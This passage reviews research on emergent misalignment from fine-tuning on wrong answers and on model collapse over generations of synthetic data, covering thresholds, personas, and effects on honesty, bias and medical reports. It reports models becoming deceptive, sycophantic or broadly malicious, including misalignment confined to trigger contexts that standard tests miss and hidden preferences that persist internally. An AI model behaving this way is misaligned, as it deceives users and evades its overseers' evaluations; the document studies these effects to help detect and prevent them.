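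Nadaf tested a similar idea on one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the model identical answers attributed to either a reckless or a cautious speaker, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Removing these differences throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random ones had almost no effect. Adding the recorded differences to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the misaligned answers may have disappeared because the model hadn't learned the advice in the first place.

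Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, closer prompts drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that were only instructed to act as an evil character did not show this pattern.

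The format of the training text also affected misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Both changes reduced misalignment, by an average of 52.5% across their tests. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* similarly found that misalignment spread easily between subjects within the same task, such as tutoring, but much less between different tasks.

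The two accounts are compatible if fine-tuning strengthens a persona that the model adopts mainly in contexts similar to its training data. If so, a false statement in an encyclopedia-style document may affect the model's advice less than the same statement in a conversation. These studies did not test such documents.

### How much of the data has to be wrong

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were incorrect with subtly wrong health advice, and at 75% with insecure code. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, when the models still scored zero for misalignment.

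In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o with five proportions of wrong answers. The table shows how often the resulting models gave harmful answers to general questions outside their field.

| Share of wrong answers | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
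| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 38.9% | 29.7% | 46.5% | 0% |

The study also covered health, but the paper prints the finance figures again in place of the health results. Its conclusion warns of a dramatic drop in safety when 10% of the data is wrong, but its tables show no harmful answers until more than half of it is wrong.

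The models' competence in their own field suffered sooner. With obvious errors in finance, the judge rated none of about 100 answers to financial questions as poor or dangerous when 25% of the training data was wrong, 10 when 50% was wrong, 57 at 75% and 84 at 90%. The share of "excellent" answers fell from 89% in the original model to 16% when only 10% of the data was wrong, but the errors probably explain little of this fall, since the share was almost the same (14%) at 25%. Ouyang and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on entirely correct answers, which would have shown how much of the fall came from fine-tuning itself.

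Their threshold of 50% to 75% for finance and law is higher than OpenAI's 25% for health. The percentages in their tables are consistent with about 40 graded answers per model. With a sample that small, a model whose true rate of harmful answers was 7% would have a 5% chance of giving none, so they could easily have missed the mild misalignment that OpenAI found. The studies also covered different fields, and almost a quarter of OpenAI's test questions were about health, which may have made the effect of wrong health advice easier to detect. In both studies, insecure code had to make up a larger share of the training data than wrong advice to have an effect, if it had one at all.

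### Dishonesty at lower shares

A model can become less honest without becoming malicious. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model treats as true and then pressures it to say otherwise. In one example, a customer asks whether a product is safe, and the model has information that it contains harmful substances.

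*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports the effects of mixing wrong medical answers into the Alpaca dataset. With 1% wrong answers, the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B fell by 25% relative to the original model, and that of Llama 3.1 8B fell by 8%. The paper reports that 1% to 5% of bad examples is enough to cause substantial dishonesty, with milder effects at lower shares.

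Results were less consistent on a second benchmark, DeceptionBench, which compares a model's reasoning with its final answer. Llama's deception rate was 25.7% after training on Alpaca alone, 21.1% with 5% wrong medical answers, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. Qwen's rate rose more steadily, from 18.9% to 26.3% with 20% wrong answers. These results weaken the evidence from the MASK scores that a few per cent of wrong answers damages honesty.

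### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

A threshold for misalignment also depends on how researchers test the model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when instructed to write its answers as a Python string, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with only 20% insecure code in the mix, and some misalignment remained with 5%.

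The same pattern appeared when GPT-4o was fine-tuned on a set of recipes. A fifth of them were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were safe. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The safe recipes had taught the model to limit its misaligned answers to contexts related to fish, so an ordinary test that didn't mention fish would have missed them.

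Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that misalignment is easy to reverse, though not always completely. They took a model misaligned by training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not quite returned to their original level after 180 steps.

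In the later study, GPT-4o also behaved well on standard questions after training on 10,000 good conversations. When it was told to answer as a Python string, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that instruction. That is still a large improvement, so training on correct data at the end is worthwhile, but a developer should also test the model on prompts that resemble the bad data.

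### Answers the model knows to be wrong

If wrong answers can corrupt a model, the effect might depend on whether the model recognises them as wrong. *Knowingly Wrong*, by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, tested this on subjects where a wrong answer does little harm: school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. The researchers told a model to answer each question incorrectly, then had it rewrite the answer three times to make it more wrong. GPT-4.1-mini graded all the versions for wrongness, and the researchers sorted them into five levels.

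For example, the correct answer to one mathematical problem was 108. An answer at the mildest level of error had correct working but a final result of 110. One at the highest level used wrong values for most of the numbers and gave 240. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, the mildest wrong answer was Madrid, and the most extreme placed it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level and tested it on unrelated questions. In mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the highest. They also measured how much probability the original model gave to each kind of wrong answer compared with the correct one. The lower this relative probability, the more misaligned the model became after fine-tuning, with a correlation above 0.8 in each of the four subjects. Scores on general knowledge changed little, so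 the training had not simply damaged the model.

After fine-tuning, the model gave wrong answers when it wrote freely but still tended to choose the correct ones in multiple-choice questions. The researchers think this conflict causes the misalignment. That explanation would fit the persona account, since a character who knowingly says false things is a liar, and liars in the pretraining text probably do other bad things. Dishonesty, overconfidence and scheming were also the traits that increased most in the fine-tuned models.

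Wrongness and disbelief rise together in this experiment, so it cannot show which of them matters. A further test separated them better by teaching each of 12 false facts in two ways. One of these facts was that Remain won the United Kingdom's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. For one dataset, the researchers told a model to answer questions on the subject incorrectly and never admit it. For the other, they gave it a detailed description of a world in which Remain had won and told it that it knew this to be true. They removed these prompts before training, so the student saw only questions and answers.

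They then used a classifier that reads a model's internal activity to score how true different statements appear to the model. The surviving belief in the true fact is

$$\frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{s}_{\text{true}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{false}}$ are the average scores of the true and false versions, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated prompts. A large positive value means the model still represents the truth even though it states the falsehood. A negative value means it has come to believe the falsehood.

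For 11 of the 12 facts, the answers from the detailed false world caused less misalignment than the instructed answers. Most students trained on the detailed-world answers had a negative surviving belief. In both datasets, misalignment rose with surviving belief. The correlation was 0.96 for the instructed answers and 0.80 for the detailed-world answers after leaving out one exception, a fact about Pluto.

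The comparison may be confounded, because the model that wrote the instructed answers was deliberately deceiving the user, and this may have left traces in the text. A simple classifier could tell the two datasets apart by their wording with 89% accuracy, although it did much worse on facts it had not seen. The strong correlation within the instructed set is harder to explain this way, since all those answers came from similar instructions, but the facts differ in many ways besides how firmly the model believes them. The study used only LoRA and models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

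### Subtle errors and obvious errors

The result from *Knowingly Wrong* seems to contradict OpenAI's. If disbelief causes misalignment, obvious errors should cause more of it than subtle ones, but Wang and colleagues found that subtle errors caused slightly more.

Part of the difference may come from the scoring. OpenAI's grader counted satirical and absurd answers as incoherent, and the researchers replaced incoherent answers. Models trained on obvious errors gave such answers more often, so this rule could have hidden some of their bad behaviour.

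An error that is subtle to a human reader may still be easy for the model to detect. GPT-4o wrote the subtly wrong answers on request, so it could probably identify most of them as wrong, and the researchers then trained GPT-4o on them. Both of OpenAI's datasets could therefore correspond to the higher levels in *Knowingly Wrong* and contain nothing like the mildest mathematical slips. Plausible bad advice about medicine or money can also do more harm than a ridiculous answer, because someone might follow it. The student may learn from the advice's harmfulness as well as its falsehood.

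Other studies do not show a consistent order either. In the results of Ouyang and colleagues, subtle errors did more damage when 90% of the data was wrong and less when 75% was. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct, subtly wrong and severely wrong answers and measured its total deception rate on DeceptionBench:

| Training subject | Correct | Subtly wrong | Severely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
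| Code | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| Mathematics | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Medicine | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |

The mathematics results fit *Knowingly Wrong* best, since subtle errors had almost no effect. But mathematics is also the subject where a wrong answer is least likely to hurt anyone. The findings are probably compatible if disbelief and harmfulness both contribute, but this explanation is untested because OpenAI did not measure how much GPT-4o believed the answers it was trained on.

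### Which wrong answers do the damage

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested whether it is enough to remove only the most dangerous examples of wrong advice from a dataset. They used influence functions to rank examples of OpenAI's wrong advice on cars, careers and education by how much each contributed to misaligned answers. They then retrained OLMo 3 7B without each set of examples they chose to remove, 12 times per set.

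The model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time when trained on all 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. Removing the 20% of examples with the most influence lowered this to about 40%, removing a random 20% hardly changed it, and removing the 20% with the least influence raised it to almost 55%. The examples clearly differ in their effect, but those left after each removal were still enough to misalign the model.

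Training on a random 5% of the wrong advice, about 295 examples, misaligned the model as much as training on the full set. The misalignment rate was up to 60% with the most influential 5% and about 20% with the least influential 5%. In OpenAI's mixtures, however, 300 wrong answers among 5,700 correct ones left the misalignment score at zero. The models and subjects differ, but the comparison suggests that the proportion of wrong answers matters more than their number, and that correct answers counteract them. The quick recovery of OpenAI's misaligned models suggests the same.

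It is unclear what makes an example influential. An LLM judge's ratings of wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but choosing examples by these ratings changed the model less than choosing them by influence. Paulo and colleagues also found that the most influential examples differ between models. For car advice, rankings from most pairs of models correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, and for careers and education some correlations were negative. Rankings from repeated runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. A developer therefore can't compile one list of dangerous examples that works for every student model.

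Removing wrong advice in general is more promising than ranking it by influence. In an equal mix of good and bad advice, WildGuard, an ordinary safety classifier, separated the two almost perfectly. Filtering with it changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering by influence did. Such filtering probably wouldn't work for wrong trivia or mathematics, since safety classifiers rarely flag false text that looks harmless.

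### Errors in ordinary synthetic data

In nearly all of these experiments, the errors were deliberate. OpenAI's closest test of unintended errors used human-written text, including 5,039 poor answers to mathematical questions and 6,000 insecure functions from public code. Fine-tuning on these datasets caused only slightly more misalignment than fine-tuning on sound human text, and not consistently. The models that gave misaligned answers also gave incoherent ones. Among models with less than 5% incoherent answers, misalignment stayed below 1%, and the toxic persona feature was hardly active.

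This suggests that honest mistakes are much less dangerous than deliberate ones. But the models became incoherent after only 5 to 10 training steps, so those still coherent enough to pass the limit had learned little from the data. Wang and colleagues do not rule out emergent misalignment from human text. Poor answers are also not necessarily false, and it is unknown whether GPT-4o believed them.

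Ordinary synthetic data differs from the experimental datasets in ways that should mostly reduce the risk. Text written from a source contains about 6% errors, well below the shares at which researchers have found broad misalignment. Answers from memory come closer to those shares, since the older models that Braga and colleagues tested were wrong on over a third of questions. But a teacher that makes an honest mistake usually gives the answer it considers most likely, and a student with similar knowledge will probably accept that answer too. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, the student should then learn a false fact without much change in its conduct. The plausible errors that students absorb most easily, as in the experiments of Slocum and colleagues, may therefore affect their moral conduct least.

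The student does not always share its teacher's beliefs, though. Developers sometimes use a small, cheap model to rewrite text for a much larger one, which may recognise many of the small model's mistakes. In a similar case, Hosen's chatbot replaced its correct answer about Australian Medicare with Gemini's false one, but Hosen did not test whether the chatbot's moral conduct had changed.

Text from another model may also affect a student model more than text the student wrote. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to give such answers. When they repeated the instruction in the test, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if Qwen3-32B had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a similar test, Qwen3-32B was no less misaligned when trained on its own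 answers than on another model's.

Spreading errors over many subjects does not necessarily make them safer. Nadaf kept the amount of bad training text fixed but spread it over four fields instead of one. The mixture raised the probability the model assigned to misaligned continuations slightly more than the combined effect of the separate fields would predict. Grading the model's answers did not confirm this. The answers were misaligned 26.9% of the time for the mixture and 15.4% on average for the single fields, but that difference could be chance, and a mixture of only two fields reached 41%. All of this text was deliberately bad, so the experiment is weak evidence about a mostly accurate dataset with scattered mistakes.

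The risk is probably greatest when a developer corrects or updates something the model firmly believes. *Knowingly Wrong* tested only false updates, but a true one, such as a change in the law, can also conflict with what the model knows. The paper recommends checking whether the model both states and believes the new fact. It excluded facts about events after the model's training data ended, because the model had no earlier belief for them to contradict. Such facts should be less of a problem, but this was not tested.

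## Whether errors grow or fade over successive generations of models

A student model can then write training text for another student. If every model repeats its teacher's errors and adds some of its own, the errors build up over generations. They could also fade, because students learn from other text too and copy their teachers imperfectly.

### Model collapse

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues published experiments in which each model learned only from text generated by the previous one. The models got steadily worse, an effect known as model collapse. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two phases, in which the model first loses rare content and then, after many generations, nearly all its variety.

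Much of the loss comes from sampling. If a name makes up one in every million words, a sample of a million words has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model trained only on a sample without the name won't learn it and so can't pass it on. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) concludes from these experiments that developers must keep adding fresh human text.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). In their experiments, they kept the old text when adding new text, so each model trained on the original human text plus all the synthetic text produced so far. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), this prevented collapse in several kinds of model, including language models.

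Both results appear in a small experiment in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026). Le trained a very simple model, which predicts each word from the two before it, on passages from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The table shows how many of the rarer words were still in the training text after twelve generations, relative to the first training set.

| Training text in each generation | Rarer words kept |
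|---|---|
| Only the previous model's text | 20% |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% |
| All earlier text, human and synthetic | 100% |

A small amount of human text had a large effect. The 10% of fresh text contained only 15% of the rarer words, and copying preserved the rest from earlier generations.

How much synthetic text is safe depends partly on what counts as collapse. *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues that a synthetic share of only 1% can cause "strong" collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that adding more data stops improving the model, which can happen even if quality doesn't fall from one generation to the next.

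### A simple model of accumulating errors

Studies of model collapse mostly measure variety or how well a model predicts human text, and neither is the same as the number of false statements. The following equation is only an illustration of how errors might accumulate. Let $e$ be the share of a model's statements that are false, $s$ the synthetic share of the next model's training text, $r$ the share of false statements that a filter removes, and $n$ the new errors that each model adds. Then

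$$e_{\text{next}} = n + s(1-r)\,e.$$

Suppose $n$ is 2%. If all the training text is synthetic and nobody filters it, the error rate rises by two percentage points every generation. If half the text is synthetic, the rate settles at 4%, because each model inherits only half of its teacher's errors. With a filter that also removes half of the errors, it settles at 2.7%. In general, the rate settles at

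$$\frac{n}{1 - s(1-r)}$$

as long as $s(1-r)$ is below 1. The result is very sensitive when the synthetic share is high. With no filter and a synthetic share of 90%, the error rate settles at 20%.

The equation assumes that a student copies errors in exact proportion, but students can exaggerate a majority view and ignore one-off mistakes. It leaves out errors in human text, true statements that the filter discards, and the possibility that later models add fewer new errors because they are better. In the first case, it also can't hold indefinitely, because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

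A single value for $r$ also hides the fact that filters catch random slips more easily than misconceptions that the checker shares. Suppose half of the new errors are slips, of which the filter removes 80%, and half are shared misconceptions, of which it removes none. With a synthetic share of 50%, slips settle at 1.1% and misconceptions at 2%. Misconceptions then make up almost two thirds of all errors, though they were half of the new ones.

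### One fact over many generations

Seddik and colleagues analysed a simple statistical model of text that shows what happens to a single uncertain fact. For example, a teacher model might give 1932 as a bridge's opening year in 70% of its documents and 1933 in the rest. Each new model learns the proportions in its training text, then generates the next model's training text by sampling from them. The proportions shift slightly by chance each time until eventually one year disappears, and without human text it never returns.

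Seddik and colleagues proved that a chain's probability of ending up with a particular answer equals that answer's original share. In this example, 70% of such chains would end with a model that always gives the correct year, and 30% with one that always gives the wrong year. The error rate averaged over many chains therefore stays at 30%, although in each chain it eventually reaches either 0% or 100%.

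The time this takes depends on how often the subject comes up. Their bounds give an average of between 9 and 39 generations if each training set mentions the opening year ten times, and at least 840 if each mentions it a thousand times. Obscure facts, which teachers most often get wrong, would therefore become fixed much sooner.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, also found that common content survives for a long time. If a word occurs $c$ times in the original text, the probability that it survives $k$ generations is at least

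$$1 - e^{-c/k}.$$

A word that occurs 100 times has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 generations, while a word that occurs once has at least a 1% chance.

These results apply to models that estimate proportions almost as well as the data allow, which real networks may not do. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that a large bias in the estimates can make collapse much faster. Le found that networks can lose rare words either faster or more slowly than sampling alone would cause. A small network that wrote text letter by letter misspelled most rare words in its first generation and kept only 4% of them after six generations. But when Le fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model, only on its predecessors' text, 59% of the rarer words remained after ten generations, while sampling alone would have left 33%. Every generation restarted from the original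 pretrained model, which probably restored some of the lost words.

### Wrong answers in good form

Keisha and colleagues tested factual accuracy directly. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on Wikipedia passages and had it continue passages of the same kind. They then trained the next generation on text that was 25%, 50% or 100% model-generated, with real text making up any remainder. They tested each generation on 500 exam questions about geography, history, religion and general facts.

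Accuracy fell sooner when the synthetic share was higher. With shares of 25% and 50%, the models kept giving short, well-formed answers as their accuracy declined. When asked about Spain's motives in the Americas, the fourth-generation model in the 25% run correctly answered that Spain wanted to expand its territories. The sixth-generation model answered that the Spanish were escaping oppression at home, and assigned this answer a probability of 94%. In the 100% run, accuracy fell quickly, and the models then stopped producing readable answers. A developer who checked only whether answers looked right would notice the problem in the 100% run but not in the other two.

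The paper is inconsistent on some important details. In the main text, the percentage is the share of synthetic text, but in one part of the appendix it is the share of real text. The main text is probably right, since the 100% run deteriorated fastest. The unmodified starting model also gives different answers to the Spanish question in different runs, although it should be the same model each time.

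The result is also hard to attribute to inherited errors. None of the runs used only real text, so it is unclear how much accuracy the models would have lost from repeated fine-tuning alone. The generated text related to the exam questions only by chance, so the models probably forgot facts more than they learned false ones from their predecessors. In a later experiment, Keisha and colleagues used only passages related to world religions. Accuracy on questions about that subject then fell by 0.05 percentage points per generation instead of 0.84, which also suggests that forgetting caused much of the decline.

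Losses can be uneven across skills. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school mathematics after fine-tuning it on accumulated synthetic data. The model improved at its stronger skills and got worse at its weaker ones. An average score could therefore stay about the same while the model lost some of its abilities.

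### Facts that go out of date

A perfectly copied fact can also become false. Le compares this with a result in the study of cultural evolution, where people who copy others save the cost of learning for themselves but risk copying behaviour that no longer works. Le's equation has the same form as the illustration above, but follows what a model knows instead of its errors:

$$q_{\text{next}} = \phi + (1-\phi)\,\sigma\,(1-u)\,q.$$

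Here $q$ is the share of facts that the model has right, $\phi$ is the share that fresh human text supplies, $\sigma$ is the chance that a fact survives copying, and $u$ is the chance that it changes between generations. Suppose fresh text supplies 30% of the facts and 90% of the others survive copying. If no facts change, the share the model has right settles at 81%. If 10% of facts change in each generation, that share settles at 69%, and the model gives outdated answers for about another 12%.

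Le tested this with 2,000 invented facts that changed at a set rate. Le measured $\phi$ and $\sigma$ in a world where nothing changed, and from them predicted accuracy and outdated answers in the changing world to within 0.03 on average for all but the most common facts. Models that started from their predecessor's parameters instead of the original ones kept more facts when nothing changed, but gave more outdated answers when facts changed.

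The supply of fresh text may shrink. If people can ask a model instead of finding something out themselves, fewer will write about what they find. In Le's theory, this continues until asking the model is no better than finding out directly, given the extra effort finding out takes. The model's reliability then depends on the size of that effort, and some people must still make it.

### Medical records

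Hospitals could create such a loop if they train models on records that earlier models helped write. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with radiology reports, clinical notes and discharge summaries. Each generation started from the same pretrained model and trained only on the previous generation's text.

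By the fourth generation, rare findings had disappeared from a sample of generated radiology reports. The reports mentioned no masses, nodules or fractures, and mostly covered common conditions such as pneumonia. Two physicians also edited 100 generated discharge summaries until they were fit to use. They had to change 57% of the text in the first generation and about 88% in the third and fourth.

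In another experiment, each generation of models was given real chest X-rays but trained on reports written by the previous generation. The share of unique reports fell from 96.2% to 0.9%. False reassurance, meaning a report of no acute findings when the X-ray showed a serious condition, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The models left out real findings but did not invent more than before. Having the correct images did not make up for training on poor reports.

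Some of the paper's details conflict. It says that the models became worse at detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, but also that they reported it in 95% of images. It gives the fall in an overall safety score as 55% in one place and 70% in another. These conflicts make the exact figures less reliable, but variety fell in every kind of record tested.

He and colleagues then tried three remedies: mixing in real reports, generating more synthetic ones, and filtering. The filter gave priority to synthetic reports that resembled real ones and to unusual real reports. They compared the remedies by perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. The table shows perplexity on real radiology reports after four generations; at the start it was about 5.

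| Training text | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| Synthetic only, 5,000 reports per generation | 211.5 |
| Synthetic only, rising to 25,000 reports | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.2 |
| 25% real, with the filter | 8.1 |
| 50% real | 6.8 |
| 75% real | 6.2 |

Real text made by far the biggest difference. Adding more synthetic text did not help, and the results for synthetic text alone varied too much to show whether it did further harm. The filter hardly changed perplexity but preserved more varied language. With 25% real text, the models used 43 different words without the filter and 93 with it, compared with thousands at the start, so even the filtered reports were extremely repetitive. He and colleagues did not test whether any of the remedies reduced false reassurance, the result that matters most to patients.

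### Gaps between men and women

Social bias can increase before a model's general ability falls much. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies from the first 30 tokens of the real ones, trained it on the results, and repeated the process. After each round, they asked it to choose the right profession for real biographies it had not seen, and compared its accuracy for men and women. Their gap score is the average of the squared differences over all professions.

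| Training round | Gap score | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Human biographies | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| Synthetic, round 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% |
| Synthetic, round 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% |
| Synthetic, round 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% |
| Synthetic, round 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% |
| Synthetic, round 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% |

After one round, the gap had widened and the model's general knowledge had hardly changed. The model had become relatively better at recognising nurses who were women and professors who were men, in line with familiar stereotypes. Its perplexity on its own training text improved from 16.1 to 10.6, so a developer who watched only that figure would have thought training was going well.

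However, training on the human biographies had already raised the gap score from 10.3 to 13.2, a slightly larger increase than the first synthetic round caused. By the fifth round, general knowledge scores had fallen by ten percentage points, so other tests would also reveal the decline. The widening gap is therefore more an early warning than a separate problem.

Bias did not always keep growing. When the model wrote each biography from three human examples instead of continuing a real one, the gap score rose to 18.8 in the second round and fell to 13.5 by the fifth. By then, the model did no better than guessing on general knowledge and was worse at identifying professions overall. The gap may have narrowed because the model had become worse for everyone.

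Restarting from an earlier model in each round protected general knowledge better but did not reliably limit bias. With continued biographies, the final gap score was 17.9 with restarts and 19.4 without. With the three-example method, it was 18.9 with restarts and 13.5 without. Scores often changed by several points between rounds, so small differences between methods mean little.

### Openly expressed traits

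A trait might strengthen as it passes from model to model, so that a slightly flattering model leads to a very flattering one. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) with seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, misanthropy, sycophancy, general misalignment and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. The models expressed these traits openly in their text, so the experiment did not test subliminal learning.

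The researchers first fine-tuned a model on examples of a trait. That model then answered questions about personal dilemmas, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on its answers. They repeated this cycle, starting from the original model each time. A GPT-4o-mini judge scored the strength of the trait out of 100, and the researchers counted the trait as amplified if its score rose by at least 15 points from the fourth cycle onwards.

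The traits mostly faded or stayed at about the same level. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model trained on 24 examples and each later one on 30 or 40, but it almost disappeared by the sixth cycle when the first model trained on 26. When a run in which a trait grew was repeated with a different random seed, the trait usually didn't grow again. With 250 or more answers per cycle, mystical bliss held steady, and in some runs it lasted for 20 cycles.

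Training on documents instead of answers gave a similar result, and the trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. When it did grow, the writing usually became incoherent. The most superstitious model ended up producing little except emojis associated with luck. A developer would notice such incoherent writing long before the trait reached many later models.

Direct preference optimisation was the exception. In each cycle, the researchers treated the latest model's answers as better than the original model's and continued training from the latest model. Traits grew under a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme, and the answers often remained coherent. When every cycle restarted from the original model, this growth almost entirely disappeared.

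The difference makes sense because a fresh model that imitates its predecessor can copy the trait only imperfectly, while repeated preference training pushes the same model further from where it began. Flattery could grow this way in practice if users reward it and a developer keeps updating the same model on their ratings. In these experiments, though, the newest model's answers always counted as the preferred ones, while real users would probably stop preferring a trait once it became excessive.

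### A hidden preference over ten generations

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed a hidden trait, a preference for owls, through ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B. Vo and colleagues trained students on filtered lists of numbers, as Cloud and colleagues had, but they fine-tuned the first teacher on text about owls and had each student write the numbers for the next. Every student started as a copy of the original model.

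When asked to choose an animal, the teachers named owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model never named owls in 300 answers. Most of the drop occurred in the first step, when the training text changed from sentences about owls to numbers. After that, each generation kept about 90% of the previous generation's rate on average. In the equation for errors, this is like an inherited error with no new source, which fades at a slow, steady rate.

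The tenth generation's preference depended on context. When the researchers removed the system prompt used in training, none of 180 answers mentioned owls. But the models' internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the owl-loving teachers' did. When the researchers added the tenth generation's internal change to the original model at the highest strength they tested, the original model named owls in 19% of its answers on average, even without the system prompt. A test of a model's answers could therefore miss a preference that remains inside it. Nobody has tested whether a model that shows no sign of a trait can still pass it on.

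These figures come from only three chains, and the researchers chose two of them because a high proportion of the teacher's replies passed the filter. That proportion ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% among teachers that differed only in their random seed. In a fourth chain, so few replies passed that the trait disappeared. All the training text in every generation was synthetic. Adding human text would probably make the preference fade faster, but the researchers did not test this.

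### Checking the text in every generation

A filter that works well once can have a different effect when a developer uses it repeatedly. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this mathematically with linear regression, in which a model estimates a list of numbers, $\theta$, whose true values are $\theta^\star$, from data. A verifier has its own estimate, $\theta_c$, and accepts a synthetic example only if it is close enough to what $\theta_c$ predicts.

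In the first rounds, filtering can improve the model because it removes random errors. After many rounds, however, the model's estimate moves to $\theta_c$. Its remaining error is then

$$\lVert \theta^\star - \theta_c \rVert,$$

the distance between the verifier's estimate and the truth. A stricter verifier changes how quickly the model gets there, but not where it ends up. If the verifier is biased, early gains can stop or even reverse.

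Yi and colleagues found the same pattern in small neural networks. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits became clearer with a verifier and deteriorated badly without one. Experiments with a small language model that summarised news articles also supported the theory.

If language models behave in this way, a developer who uses the same LLM judge for every generation will gradually make the models agree with the judge. That would remove many errors that the judge can recognise, but the models would also acquire its misconceptions and its idea of a balanced opinion. Changing the judge or checking against outside sources would help more than making the same judge stricter.

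Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* that errors grow exponentially without enough real data. They also prove that, under certain conditions, filtering the training text by the model's own confidence can prevent collapse without an outside verifier, even when all the text is synthetic.

Filtering by a model's own confidence may prevent collapse, but it would usually let through errors that the model repeats every time, because confidence is a poor guide to those errors. Filtering for likely text can also remove the rare content that the model is in danger of losing. In Le's experiment with Darwin's text, keeping the half of the samples that the model rated most likely left 24% of the rarer words after twelve generations, barely more than the 20% left by keeping a random half. Keeping the half that looked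 most likely when compared with a separate set of human text left only 2%. A filter that favoured rare words kept 56%, but the resulting models were worse at predicting human text. The proof by Fu and colleagues may still be correct, since these filters need not meet its conditions, but a developer can't assume that filtering by confidence will work.

### How closely these loops resemble real training

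Most of these experiments use much harsher conditions than ordinary training. Seddik and colleagues call the fully synthetic loop unlikely in real applications and treat it as a worst case. Developers normally keep their human text, filter what they add, and use text from several models instead of one predecessor. They also test new models before using them to write training data, and would be unlikely to keep a radiology model that gives almost every patient the same report.

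Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, found that a constant proportion of real data is enough to keep such a loop stable. Le's experiments agree, since any fresh text stopped the decline, but knowledge can still stabilise at a lower level, as it did with 10% fresh text. Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, ran a more realistic test by continuing a model's pretraining. Accuracy fell consistently when the synthetic share was high, and realistic filtering only partly reduced the damage.

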